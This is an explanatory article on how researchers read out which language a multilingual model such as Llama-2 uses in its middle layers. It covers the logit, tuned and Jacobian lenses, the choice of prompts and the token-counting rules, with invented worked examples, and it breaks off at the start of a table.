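# Reading which language a multilingual model uses at each layer

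## What is measured, and the question behind it

Multilingual language models read and continue text in many languages, although most of their training text is often English. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out which language, if any, such a model uses between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. They usually convert the model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next piece of text, then compare the probability of the right word in English with that of its translation in another language.

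In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, four French words with their Chinese translations, in pairs like "neige" and 雪 or "montagne" and 山. A fifth line gave the French word "fleur" and stopped at the quotation mark that would open the Chinese translation. The model's last layer ranked 花, the correct translation, first. Wendler and colleagues also read out the earlier layers as though each were the last, a technique called the logit lens. The middle layers gave the English word "flower", even though the prompt contained only French and Chinese.

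The model may have translated "fleur" into English and then translated the English into Chinese, but the same observation has at least one other explanation. Understanding it takes some knowledge of how a model gets from text to a prediction.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. The developers fix the list of all tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. Llama-2's vocabulary holds 32,000 tokens. Common words tend to have their own token, and the model has to assemble other words from pieces. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the French word "nuage" ("cloud"), which begins with the token "nu", so a model about to write "nuage" has to put its probability on "nu". The opening case is simpler because Wendler and colleagues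 picked Chinese words that are single tokens, as are their English translations.

The model first turns every token of the prompt into a vector, which in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model, and every layer adds something to it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector after layer j, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from the vectors at this position and all earlier positions. The vector after a layer is called the hidden state (many papers call it the "latent" or "residual stream"). The hidden state at the last position of the prompt matters most here, because the model predicts the next token from it. The hidden state has the same number of entries after every layer, so a researcher can apply operations built for the state after layer 32 to the state after layer 20.

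That machinery has two parts. The unembedding matrix contains one row for every token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector as long as the hidden state. To score a token, the model multiplies its row with the hidden state, number by number, and adds up the products:

zₜ = uₜ · h

For rows of similar length, the score is higher the more closely the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's row. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

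P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

In this formula, the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If one token's score is two points higher than another's, its probability is e², or about 7.4, times as high, whatever the scores of the remaining tokens.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. He or she compared the matrix of token vectors to a dictionary between the model's internal space and its vocabulary, usable at any layer, and cautioned that token scores reveal some of the information in a hidden state, while other information may have no visible effect on them. This caveat also applies to everything since built on the method.

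For a given prompt and layer, the language probability of English is the total probability of all tokens that can begin the correct English word. The language probability of Chinese is the same sum for the Chinese word. The two need not add up to one, because unrelated tokens also receive probability, and in some layers they may receive nearly all of it. Averaging each language's sums over many prompts and plotting them against the layer number gives one curve per language. Researchers use the term "latent language" for the language whose words get the most probability in the model's middle layers.

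### Stems and inflected forms

The phrase "the correct word" is ambiguous because words change form with grammar. The English plural "flowers" is an inflected form of "flower", made by adding an ending to the stem "flower". Finnish has far more inflected forms, and the stem can change too. The dictionary form for "flower" is "kukka", but "of the flower" is "kukan", "in the flower" is "kukassa", and the "flowers" in "she picks flowers" is "kukkia". The stem has one k in "kukan" and "kukassa" instead of two, and in "kukkia" it loses the final a of "kukka".

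This affects the count. If a vocabulary holds "kukka" as a single token, that token can't be used to write "kukan". When a sentence calls for "kukan" and the researcher has listed only the beginnings of "kukka", the count misses some of the probability that belongs to a correct Finnish answer. Unlike ordinary sentences, a prompt that lists words and their translations mostly avoids this problem, because it asks for dictionary forms.

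### Three possible answers

Does a model trained mostly on English work in English before it answers in another language? There are reasons to suspect so. English made up 89.7 per cent of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens and Chinese only 0.13 per cent, though that is still about 2.6 billion tokens. Translating everything into English would be an efficient way to use the English data. People who work with language models sometimes have a question translated into English first, and report better answers. By 2023 the idea had reached the press. An article by Rait Piir for the Estonian outlet ERR News contained the claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

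The first answer is that this claim is literally true, and the model translates into English and back. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that the first layers convert a query into English, the middle layers solve the task in English, and the last layers produce the reply in the language of the query. Even in this version, the middle layers draw on factual knowledge from several languages while they reason in English. If this answer is right, the curve for the English word should rise in the middle layers and stay clearly above the curve for the non-English word while the model solves the task, then fall near the end as the non-English word takes over.

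The second answer is that the model works with concepts shared by all its languages. On this account, the middle layers represent something like the idea of a flower, which is not a word in any language, and the last layers find the word for it. Wendler and colleagues call the region of hidden states where this happens a concept space, and add that in a model trained mostly on English, the concepts lie nearer to English words than to those of other languages. English would then be a pivot in meaning rather than vocabulary. If the concepts lay equally near to every language, the curves for the English and Chinese words would rise together in the middle layers and separate only in the last layers. With a bias towards English, the English curve would rise first and lead until the model switched to the target language. The stronger the bias, the more the curves would resemble those the first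 answer predicts.

The third answer is that the model works in the language of the prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this possibility as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, and contrasts it with a shared core. If the third answer holds, the probability of the English word should stay low in every layer while that of the non-English word rises. Translation prompts complicate this a little because they involve two languages. When the model translates "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers might favour the French word before the Chinese one, and a plot with curves for only English and Chinese would not show it. Prompts that stay within one language, such as a Chinese sentence with a gap to fill, avoid this problem.

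Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also list three hypotheses, but they differ: a space centred on English (or on whichever language dominates the training text), a space that is neutral between languages, and a space specific to the input language. A concept space that leans towards English fits their first hypothesis about as well as their second. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises earlier research, including that of Wendler and colleagues, as evidence of internal "English-thinking", although Wendler and colleagues had argued for a concept space. "English-centric" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

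### Why a curve may not separate the first two

The third answer can be tested fairly directly, at least on prompts in a single language, because a strong lead for English in the middle layers counts against it. The first and second answers are harder to tell apart because of how the readout is calculated.

A hidden state could carry the idea of a flower and no information about language. If training has aligned the unembedding row for "flower" more closely with that idea than the row for 花, the two tokens might score 5 and 3. Softmax would then give "flower" 7.4 times the probability of 花, an 88 to 12 split between the two. A second hidden state that does encode the English word, as a step in a translation, could produce the same two scores, so both states would put the same pair of points on the plot. The numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. Softmax has to divide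 its probability among tokens, and no token stands for a concept without a language, so even a state that belongs to no language will be decoded as a word in one.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) make this point more broadly in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*. Researchers can only infer a latent language, and they have no true value to check the result against, so Bayazit and colleagues treat every such figure as an estimate that depends on the kind of evidence behind it. One kind of evidence is the tokens that a hidden state decodes into. Another is which language's typical hidden states it most resembles. The two can disagree, since a state may resemble those that French text usually produces and still decode into an English word.

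The first two answers do have different implications beyond the curve. Translating through an English word loses whatever that word leaves out. Spanish has "pez" for a fish in the water and "pescado" for a fish on the plate, but English uses "fish" for both. A model that reduced its input to the word "fish" would have to recover the distinction from the rest of the prompt, whereas a shared concept could preserve it. The answers also imply different results when a researcher alters the hidden state. Dumas and colleagues ask whether a model represents a concept and its language independently or always entangled. If they are independent, a researcher should be able to change the concept without changing the language, or the reverse. Only an experiment that changes the state can settle this, because reading the state out does not show what later layers do with it.

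### Why the answer matters

If a model works through English between question and answer, either in English words or in concepts biased towards English, English habits may carry over into its text in other languages. Wendler and colleagues think vocabulary, grammar and metaphor are likely to be affected, and suggest more tentatively that emotional stance and reasoning about time could be too. Schut and colleagues link English-centred processing to weaker performance and less fluent text in other languages, which makes it a matter of fairness to the people who use those languages. The same concern applies to latent languages other than English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), a study of models trained on a large share of Japanese, examines whether the latent language can also bias the middle layers' answers to questions about culture. A negative finding would also be informative, because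 it would leave unexplained how models perform as well as they do in languages they have seen very little of.

The other reason is practical and concerns errors. As Qian and Scherrer (2026) put it in *Language Defaults Before Content*, a model must determine both what to say and in what language to say it, and the finished output does not reveal where in the network either was settled. One known failure is a fluent answer in a language the user did not ask for. Another is a wrong word in the right language, where the output is even less help in finding the cause. When a model gets a Finnish answer wrong, it may never have represented the right concept, or it may have represented it in the middle layers and failed to produce the Finnish word. More facts in the training text might fix the first fault but would do little for the second.

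## Reading a next-token distribution from a middle layer

A researcher has to turn a middle layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities to find out whether the model represented the right concept before it produced the wrong word. The logit lens does this with the model's existing parts, so it requires access to the weights but no further training.

### The procedure

The researcher runs the prompt through the model once and stores the hidden state at the last position after every layer. To make its prediction, the model normalises the last of these states, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and takes the softmax of the scores. The logit lens applies the same three operations to the states from all the earlier layers. For layer j, the probability of token t is

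Pⱼ(t) = softmax(U · norm(hⱼ))ₜ

where U is the unembedding matrix and hⱼ is the hidden state after layer j. In Llama-2, the normalisation divides the state by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. This gives every state the same length, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. The model then multiplies each entry by a fixed factor that it learned in training. GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, uses a version that also subtracts the average entry first.

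An invented model with two layers, three tokens and a hidden state of three numbers illustrates the arithmetic. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0, 0) for "flower", (0, 2, 0) for 花 and (−1, −1, 0) for "the", and its learned factors are all 1. The prompt asks for the Chinese word for a flower. The hidden state starts as (0, 0, 5), layer 1 adds (7, 1, 0), and layer 2 adds (−5, 13, 5). The entropy in the last column measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens.

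| | Hidden state | Normalised state | Scores for "flower", 花, "the" | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 1.73) | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.58 bits |
| After layer 1 | (7, 1, 5) | (1.4, 0.2, 1) | 2.8, 0.4, −1.6 | 91%, 8%, 1% | 0.50 bits |
| After layer 2 | (2, 14, 10) | (0.2, 1.4, 1) | 0.4, 2.8, −1.6 | 8%, 91%, 1% | 0.50 bits |

The model answers 花, but the readout after layer 1 gives "flower", as in the "fleur" example from Llama-2.

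What does the reading after layer 1 mean? Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, start from the fact that the final hidden state is the state after layer j plus everything the remaining layers add:

h_final = hⱼ + fⱼ₊₁ + … + f_last

The logit lens sets all the later layers' additions to zero. The "flower" reading is therefore what the invented model would predict if layer 2 added nothing, which never happens when the model runs normally.

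Such a reading isn't guaranteed to make sense. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist pointed out that each layer could rotate the hidden state before doing anything else, and the model could still make the same predictions while the readout gave nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. Its layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information tends to stay in the same format unless there is a reason to change it. Developers also usually penalise large weights during training, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2, the readings generally went from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of the right grammatical type, and then to good guesses at the next token.

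### Normalisation, position and measure

Published versions of the logit lens handle the normalisation differently. Belrose and colleagues apply the model's complete final normalisation. *interpreting GPT* uses the normalised states without the learned factors. Wendler and colleagues describe Llama-2's hidden states as already normalised and multiply them directly by the unembedding matrix.

Dividing a state by a single number leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but alters their probabilities. Without the division, the scores after layer 1 of the invented model would be 14, 2 and −8, and "flower" would get more than 99.999 per cent instead of 91. The learned factors can also change the ranking. If the model had learned to multiply the three entries by 0.5, 4 and 1, the normalised state after layer 1 would become (0.7, 0.8, 1). The complete readout would then give 花 54 per cent and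 "flower" 44, and a researcher who left out the factors would report a detour through English that the complete readout does not show.

Which position to read depends on the question. The last position of the prompt is the natural choice for a one-word answer, but it only covers the answer's first token. To follow a word made of several tokens, the researcher has to let the model write the word and take a new reading at each step. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Latin Substrate* with models that were rewriting Malayalam words in other scripts, such as Devanagari, the script of Hindi. They wanted to know whether the words appeared in Latin letters in the intermediate layers.

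Researchers also have to decide what to report from each distribution. Ranks are easy to read and do not depend on the scale of the scores. In GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the token that the model finally chose was often near the top of the ranking by the middle layers. But a token can rank first with a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The language probability uses probabilities because, unlike ranks, they can be added up over several tokens that begin the same word. Gurgurov and colleagues combined the two measures by counting a step only if the top-ranked token was a piece of the word in Latin letters and had a probability above 0.1. They counted only steps in the last ten layers, where they had seen coherent readings, so their figures do not cover the middle of the network.

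Entropy describes the whole distribution, including tokens that belong to neither language's word:

H = −Σₜ P(t) log₂ P(t)

The entropy of a next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely. For Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. Wendler and colleagues measured around 14 bits in the early layers, which is as uncertain as an even spread over about 16,000 tokens. In those layers, the correct English word and the correct Chinese word both have almost no probability.

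High entropy in the early layers means that the hidden state does not yet favour particular next tokens, but these layers can still be processing either language. In the invented model, the state before layer 1 has one non-zero entry, which has no effect on any token's score. Wendler and colleagues think the early layers process the text already in the prompt, for example by joining the pieces of a word. A model could process a French word as French in these layers without raising the probability of any French word as the next token, so flat curves are weak evidence against the idea that a model works in the language of its prompt. When entropy is low and both curves are still near zero, the readout favours some other token, and it is worth checking which one.

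### What can distort the reading

A model applies its unembedding matrix only to last-layer states, so training doesn't directly push earlier states to be readable with that matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in hidden states became less alike as the distance between layers grew, and often changed sharply at the end of the network. In some layers, a few entries of the hidden state also varied much more than the rest. Such entries can dominate the token scores at one depth but not at another.

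Some model families are much harder to read than others. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a variant that passes each state through the model's last layer before reading it. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of both models, the top prediction was often the latest input token. If this happened on a translation prompt that ends with a quotation mark, the probability would go to the quotation mark and both language curves would drop. A method that works on Llama-2 may therefore give useless results on another multilingual model.

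Even a readable distribution can be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both in the model's final predictions and in the readings from each layer. An unbiased readout would give the same averages. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M, the smallest Pythia model they compared, and those of Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

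One source of bias is that the additions from later layers may average far from zero. Suppose layer 2 of the invented model added (−5, 13, 5) to every hidden state. The state (7, 1, 5) would then be how this model stores 花 before a fixed shift, and the lens would decode it as "flower" only because the lens leaves out that shift.

A fixed bias favours the same tokens on every prompt, so it can't by itself explain why the readout gives "flower" for "fleur" and "mountain" for "montagne". To produce those words, the hidden state must contain something about the meaning. Once the meaning is there, however, a fixed bias could affect the language curves by determining whether the English or the Chinese word gets more probability. The readout is therefore better evidence for which concept a layer represents than for which language it uses.

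The invented model also illustrates the caveat in *interpreting GPT* about information that has no effect on the scores. The states (7, 1, 5) and (7, 1, −5) give identical readings, although layer 2 could respond to them very differently. For instance, the third entry might record that the answer should be in Chinese. In real models, the effect on the scores can be weak rather than absent. Wendler and colleagues found that the token vectors of Llama-2-70B use all 8,192 dimensions, but unevenly, with a quarter of the principal directions accounting for half of the variation. Information stored in directions where the token vectors vary little will barely affect the probabilities. Wendler and colleagues use a quantity called token energy to measure how close a hidden state lies to the token vectors.

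In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) applied several readouts to models that Anthropic released in 2025, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found the logit lens useful in practice but less reliable in earlier layers. One prompt required the model to identify the planet Mars as an intermediate step to the answer "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper part of the network, but before 58 per cent of the network's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

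### A trained correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to deal with both the changing format and the bias. It applies a correction to the hidden state before the usual readout:

Pⱼ(t) = softmax(U · norm(Aⱼhⱼ + bⱼ))ₜ

The matrix Aⱼ converts the format of layer j into that of the last layer, and the vector bⱼ approximates the average of what the later layers add. Without changing the language model, Belrose and colleagues trained each layer's correction to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the layer's readings and the model's final prediction. They used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of corrections took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

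The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested. A further experiment on Pythia 410M removed single directions from the hidden states at layer 18 to test whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. If removing a direction had a larger effect on the tuned lens's reading, it generally had a larger effect on the model's output too, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

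Wendler and colleagues nevertheless chose the logit lens, because they expected the tuned lens to "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. If a hidden state encodes the English word "flower" and the model's final prediction is 花, the tuned lens is trained to map the English state to the Chinese word, so the plot won't show the intermediate step through English.

In the invented model, a correction with b = (−5, 13, 5) repairs a misleading reading if layer 2 always adds the same shift. But if the state after layer 1 encodes the English word and layer 2 translates it, the same correction hides a real step. This is hard to avoid because training only compares the reading with the final answer, so it produces the same correction in both cases. A tuned lens that shows Chinese in the middle layers is therefore poor evidence that the model skipped English.

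Experiments on Claude support the objection. Gurnee and colleagues found that when the final prediction depended on an intermediate idea, the tuned lens tended to skip that idea and give the output. In one prompt, they asked in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), which is 大 ("big"). The logit lens gave "opposite" and then "big" or "large" before the answer, whereas the tuned lens mostly gave the output, with "big" appearing only at lower ranks in some layers.

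They also found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix left the hidden state almost unchanged. Nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens there came from the added vector b, which is the same for every prompt. Better predictions at that depth therefore mostly reflect which tokens are common, and do not show that the lens has recovered the model's early prediction for a particular prompt.

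### Would a correction trained on English escape the objection?

A researcher might try to fix the tuned lens by training it only on English text. Belrose and colleagues came close to this with BLOOM. They trained and evaluated its lens on the Pile, a largely English collection, because they had no access to validation text from BLOOM's own training data. They did not test that lens on prompts in other languages, so the training objective is the best guide to how it would behave on them.

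Training the correction only on English text would partly answer the original objection, because without Chinese targets it can't learn to turn English-like states into Chinese words. But it would introduce a bias toward English. Suppose that on English prompts, layer 1 of the invented model also produces (7, 1, 5), and layer 2 then adds another (7, 1, 5), so "flower" remains the top prediction. Layer 2 can add different vectors on English and Chinese prompts because it also draws on earlier positions. A correction trained on the English prompts could learn b = (7, 1, 5), and would read the state after layer 1 as "flower" on a Chinese prompt too. One trained on the Chinese prompts would learn b = (−5, 13, 5) and read the same state as 花. Both would match the model perfectly on their own training text.

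An English reading from a correction trained only on English would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses English at that layer. A Chinese reading from the same correction would be more informative, because the training favours English, and so would an English reading from a correction trained only on Chinese. Training both corrections and comparing them on the same hidden states would be more informative than using either alone. If each favours its own training language, the readings reflect how the corrections were trained and don't show which language the model uses.

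A correction fitted to one language may also work badly on hidden states from another. For Llama-2-7B, each layer's matrix would contain almost 17 million numbers. Belrose and colleagues showed that a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA, but this does not guarantee that a lens fitted to one language will work on another.

### The Jacobian lens

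Gurnee and colleagues take a different approach, based on the effect a hidden state has on later layers. They make a small change to the state at one layer and calculate how the final hidden state would change in response, at the same position and at all later ones. For small changes this relationship is a matrix, known as the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand stretches of text to get one matrix Jⱼ per layer:

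Pⱼ(t) = softmax(U · norm(Jⱼhⱼ))ₜ

If Jⱼ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens adjusts for changes of format between layers, but its matrix comes from causal effects inside the model rather than from training to reproduce the final prediction. Averaging over prompts isolates what a state generally makes the model likely to output, now or later, from its effect on a single prompt.

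On the Chinese antonym prompt, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. It also showed the word "Chinese", the language the answer had to be in. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, one of them multilingual. Each prompt required the model to work out a known word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, and the researchers recorded how highly each lens ranked that word. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, with a substantial lead over the logit lens on the multilingual one, and the tuned lens came last. The Jacobian lens was already ahead when the researchers averaged over only ten stretches of text.

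These results make it less likely that the English readings are a quirk of the logit lens. They do not settle which language the model uses, because the comparison scores each lens on how well it finds the word the researchers expected. When that word is English, as in the antonym example, a high score means the lens is good at finding English words.

The Jacobian lens also does not solve one of the earlier problems. If layer 2 of the invented model adds the same vector to every state, a small change to the state after layer 1 reaches the end unchanged. The Jacobian lens then gives the same "flower" reading as the logit lens, because it has no equivalent of the vector b. Its matrix needs no training, but it also depends on a choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over text resembling what models see in pretraining, and if most of that was English, the matrix would mainly describe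 how hidden states lead to English words. Computing the matrix separately for English and Chinese text would show whether the language of the text matters.

All three lenses report single tokens, which limits what they can show about longer words. On a prompt that involved photosynthesis, the Jacobian lens could only produce the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a "template lens" for whole words. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word, averaged the model's hidden states at the end of these passages, and used the average, after some statistical adjustment, as a vector for the word. The template lens found "photosynthesis", and it worked about as well for four-token words as for one-token words. But it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also needs a word list and a set of passages in advance, so comparing languages would require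 both for each language.

Splitting words is a particular problem for some scripts. Gurgurov and colleagues took their example from the 2023 model Llama-2-13B because its vocabulary has whole tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3 splits the same characters into bytes, so the readings are fragments that are hard to recognise as words.

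## Choosing the words and counting their tokens in each language

A lens gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, but many tokens do not belong to one language. Wendler and colleagues mention "an", which is common in English, French and German. If a middle layer gave "an" a probability of 40 per cent, a researcher could not attribute that probability to any one of the three.

Wendler and colleagues dealt with this by using only prompts whose next word was obvious and could belong to only one language. If a Chinese sentence breaks off after "In the garden she saw a", dozens of nouns could follow, and each would get a small share of the probability, so the curve for 花 would stay low in every layer even if the model worked in Chinese throughout. If the correct word were "animal", which French and English spell the same way, the French and English curves would be identical.

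### Three kinds of prompt

The "fleur" example is a translation prompt. Wendler and colleagues built one for each word on their list and drew its four solved examples at random from the other words. The labels are the languages' own names, "Français" and "中文", so the prompt contains no English. The model has to infer from the examples that it should translate into Chinese, and it has to find the Chinese word for "fleur".

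For their main results on translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues pooled 120 prompts with German words, 118 with French words and 115 with Russian words. The same Chinese answer can therefore occur up to three times among the 353 prompts. They calculated their error bars as if the prompts were independent, so the bars are probably somewhat too narrow.

A repetition prompt has the same layout but uses one language on both sides. Each line gives a Chinese word twice, for example 山 and 山, except the last, which gives 花 once and stops where the second 花 should come. The model could copy the answer from the prompt without using its meaning. Repetition is a useful control because the task doesn't require translation. If English still leads in the middle layers, the need to translate cannot be the whole explanation.

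Fill-in-the-blank prompts, or cloze prompts, ask for a word that fits a description. Wendler and colleagues had GPT-4 write an English sentence starting with each word, replaced the word with a blank, and translated the sentences into the other languages with DeepL, a translation service. The English sentence for "flower" is 'A "___" is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens.' It follows two solved examples, with the answers "ball" and "rock". The whole prompt is in one language, and the model needs some general knowledge to recognise the object.

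The cloze prompts have weaknesses too. "Rose" or "plant" would fit the sentence about gardens almost as well as "flower", so the next word is less obvious than in the other two tasks. The Chinese sentences are translations from English and may have kept some English phrasing, which could favour English readings. The task can also be too hard. When Wendler and colleagues tried it in Estonian, Llama-2-7B gave the correct word zero probability after the last layer. They suspect the result might improve if they accepted synonyms or had people write the examples. If the model fails the task, a flat Estonian curve doesn't show which language it works in, so it makes sense to check the last layer's answers before interpreting the middle layers.

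Another way to make the next word obvious is to allow only a few answers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More from Less*, used tasks with fixed labels, such as deciding whether a product review is positive or negative. They tracked the probability of the correct label in English and in the language of the prompt, along with the total probability of all possible labels in each language. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, an open model trained mainly on English, the wrong English label got almost no probability. This comparison is helpful because if the right and wrong labels had risen together, the English curve would only have shown that the model was preparing to output some label. The drawback of this method is that two or three words are a very small sample of a language.

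### The counting rule

The single-token Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues chose from Llama-2's vocabulary came to 139, mostly nouns. With such words, the language probability could simply be the probability of one token. But a model can write the same word in more than one way. It can produce "flower" in one step, or begin with "fl" and add the rest afterwards. The general rule therefore adds up every token with which the word can begin:

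Pⱼ(language) = Σ Pⱼ(t), over all t in Start(w)

Here w is the correct word in that language, Start(w) is the set of its starting tokens, and Pⱼ(t) is the probability of token t in the reading from layer j.

To find the starting tokens, the researcher takes every prefix of the word, from the first letter to the whole word, and keeps those that are in the vocabulary. Each prefix can appear twice, with and without a leading space, because Llama-2's vocabulary often attaches the space to the word that follows it. After an opening quotation mark, the correct form of "flower" has no space, but a middle layer may still rank the form with a space higher because it is more common in English text.

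Chinese has no spaces between words, but a tokenizer can split its characters into bytes. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores most Chinese characters as three bytes, which for 花 are E8, 8A and B1 in hexadecimal. Llama-2's vocabulary has a token for every possible byte, so the model can write characters that have no token of their own. The starting tokens of 花 are therefore the character itself and the byte E8. Wendler and colleagues count bytes for Russian as well.

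### A worked example

The following distribution is an invented example of the reading from one middle layer on the "fleur" prompt, where the correct answer is 花. We assume the vocabulary has ten tokens that can start "flower": "f", "fl", "flo", "flow" and "flower", each with and without a leading space.

| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 30% | English |
| "flower" with a leading space | 21% | English |
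| "flow" | 4% | English |
| "fl" | 3% | English |
| "f" | 2% | English |
| 花 | 8% | Chinese |
| Byte E8 | 2% | Chinese |
| "flowers" with a leading space | 6% | Neither |
| "bloom" | 4% | Neither |
| "fle" | 3% | Neither |
| Other tokens in Latin letters | 11% | Neither |
| Everything else | 6% | Neither |

The remaining five starting tokens of "flower" have zero probability. The language probability of English is 30 + 21 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 60 per cent, and that of Chinese is 8 + 2 = 10 per cent. The other 30 per cent isn't counted for either language, although some of it is on English tokens such as "flowers" and "bloom". "Flowers" is excluded because it is longer than "flower" and so can't be a beginning of it, and "bloom" is excluded because it is a different word.

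Wendler and colleagues do not rescale the figures for the two languages to add up to 100 per cent. Rescaling would make a layer with 60 per cent for English and 10 per cent for Chinese look the same as one with 0.6 per cent and 0.1 per cent, since both pairs would become 86 and 14 per cent. The plot would then show a strong preference for English in the second layer, where nearly all the probability is on other tokens.

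Strictly speaking, the count measures how likely the next token is to be one that could begin the word. The probability of the model actually writing the word is

P(w) = Σ P(t) · P(rest of w | t), over all t in Start(w)

The second factor is the chance that the model completes the word after producing t. It is never more than 1, so the language probability is an upper limit on the probability of the whole word. This limit is close when t is the whole word "flower", because nothing is left to complete, but it may be far too high when t is only "f".

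### Where the count goes wrong

The token "f" also begins "fish", "fire" and "four". If a layer gives "f" a high probability because the model is about to write one of these words, the rule still counts that probability towards "flower". A tokenizer normally divides a word the same way each time, so a model that has a whole token for "flower" will rarely have seen the word begin with a separate "f" in training. Most of the probability on "f" therefore likely belongs to other words.

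The byte E8 has the same problem on a larger scale. In UTF-8, the first byte of a three-byte character contains only four bits of the character's code, so 4,096 possible codes share each first byte. Besides 花, E8 begins 茶 ("tea"), 路 ("road") and 车 ("car"). Llama-2's tokenizer uses bytes only for characters that lack their own token, and 花 has one. So if a layer puts a lot of probability on E8, the model is more likely to be predicting a rarer character.

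Repeating the count without single letters and bytes shows how much they affect the result. In the worked example, English falls from 60 to 58 per cent and Chinese from 10 to 8, which doesn't change the comparison. It would be unwise to interpret a curve that consisted mostly of such tokens.

The number of starting tokens also differs between languages. In the example, "flower" has ten and 花 has two. If an early layer spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, English would get 0.03 per cent and Chinese 0.006 per cent, only because the English list is longer. That gap is too small to see on a plot, but the fivefold ratio would dominate any analysis of the ratio between the two curves.

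Shared beginnings are more serious because they affect tokens that may have high probability. Suppose the researcher adds a French curve to the example. The starting tokens of "fleur" include "f", "fl" and "fle", so French gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 per cent. Five of those points, from "f" and "fl", already count towards English. With enough overlap, the totals for the languages could add up to more than 100 per cent.

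Chinese is a cleaner case when compared with English, but not with Japanese, in which the word for "flower" is also 花. If a layer favours 花, only the prompt suggests that the language is Chinese.

### Dropping words that begin like English

To remove the overlap with English, Wendler and colleagues dropped any French, German or Russian word that shared a starting token with its English translation from the tests in that language. Their example is "photographier", which begins with the token "photo", as does "photograph".

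This rule excludes more words than it seems to, because the vocabulary contains single letters, so two words that share only their first letter also share a token. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude "vertu" ("virtue"), "siège" ("seat"), "montagne" ("mountain") and "fleur" from the five French words in the opening prompt, leaving only "neige" ("snow"). The excluded words can still be the input for a translation into Chinese, where the French word is not one of the two that the researcher counts.

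The word counts on each side of the translation tasks show the size of the loss. Wendler and colleagues used 118 French words as inputs for translation into Chinese but only 57 as outputs for translation from Chinese. The corresponding counts were 120 and 104 for German, and 115 in both directions for Russian. This roughly fits an explanation based on shared beginnings, since English has borrowed heavily from French and Russian has a different alphabet. Some words may be missing for reasons other than the filter, because they also removed words where DeepL's translation of the cloze sentence did not match its translation of the single word.

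The filter left 56 French words and 139 Chinese ones for the repetition and cloze tasks. If results varied equally from word to word in both languages, the French error bars would be almost 60 per cent wider. That would be tolerable, but the remaining words are also not typical of French, which is a greater concern. French and English have thousands of related words, and the filter removes nearly all of them. A model might well handle "photographier" differently from "neige". It might rely on English more for "photographier", because the French and English spellings are so close, or less, because the French word is almost as familiar as the English one. The filtered French curves cannot settle this, because they cover only the words that look least like English.

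The filter also complicates comparisons between languages. If English leads by more on the Chinese prompts than on the French ones, the reason could be the language or the selection of words. A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing only the concepts that pass the filter in every language, but this makes the sample even smaller.

Zhang and colleagues considered word beginnings shared with English a source of error, and avoided them by applying the logit lens to prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. This keeps all the words but excludes the languages closest to English, where it would be most interesting to know whether relatedness makes a difference.

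### Other ways to count

Researchers have changed the counting rule in several ways to deal with these problems. Applied to the same invented distribution, the different rules give quite different figures:

| Rule | English or Latin script | Chinese or Han script |
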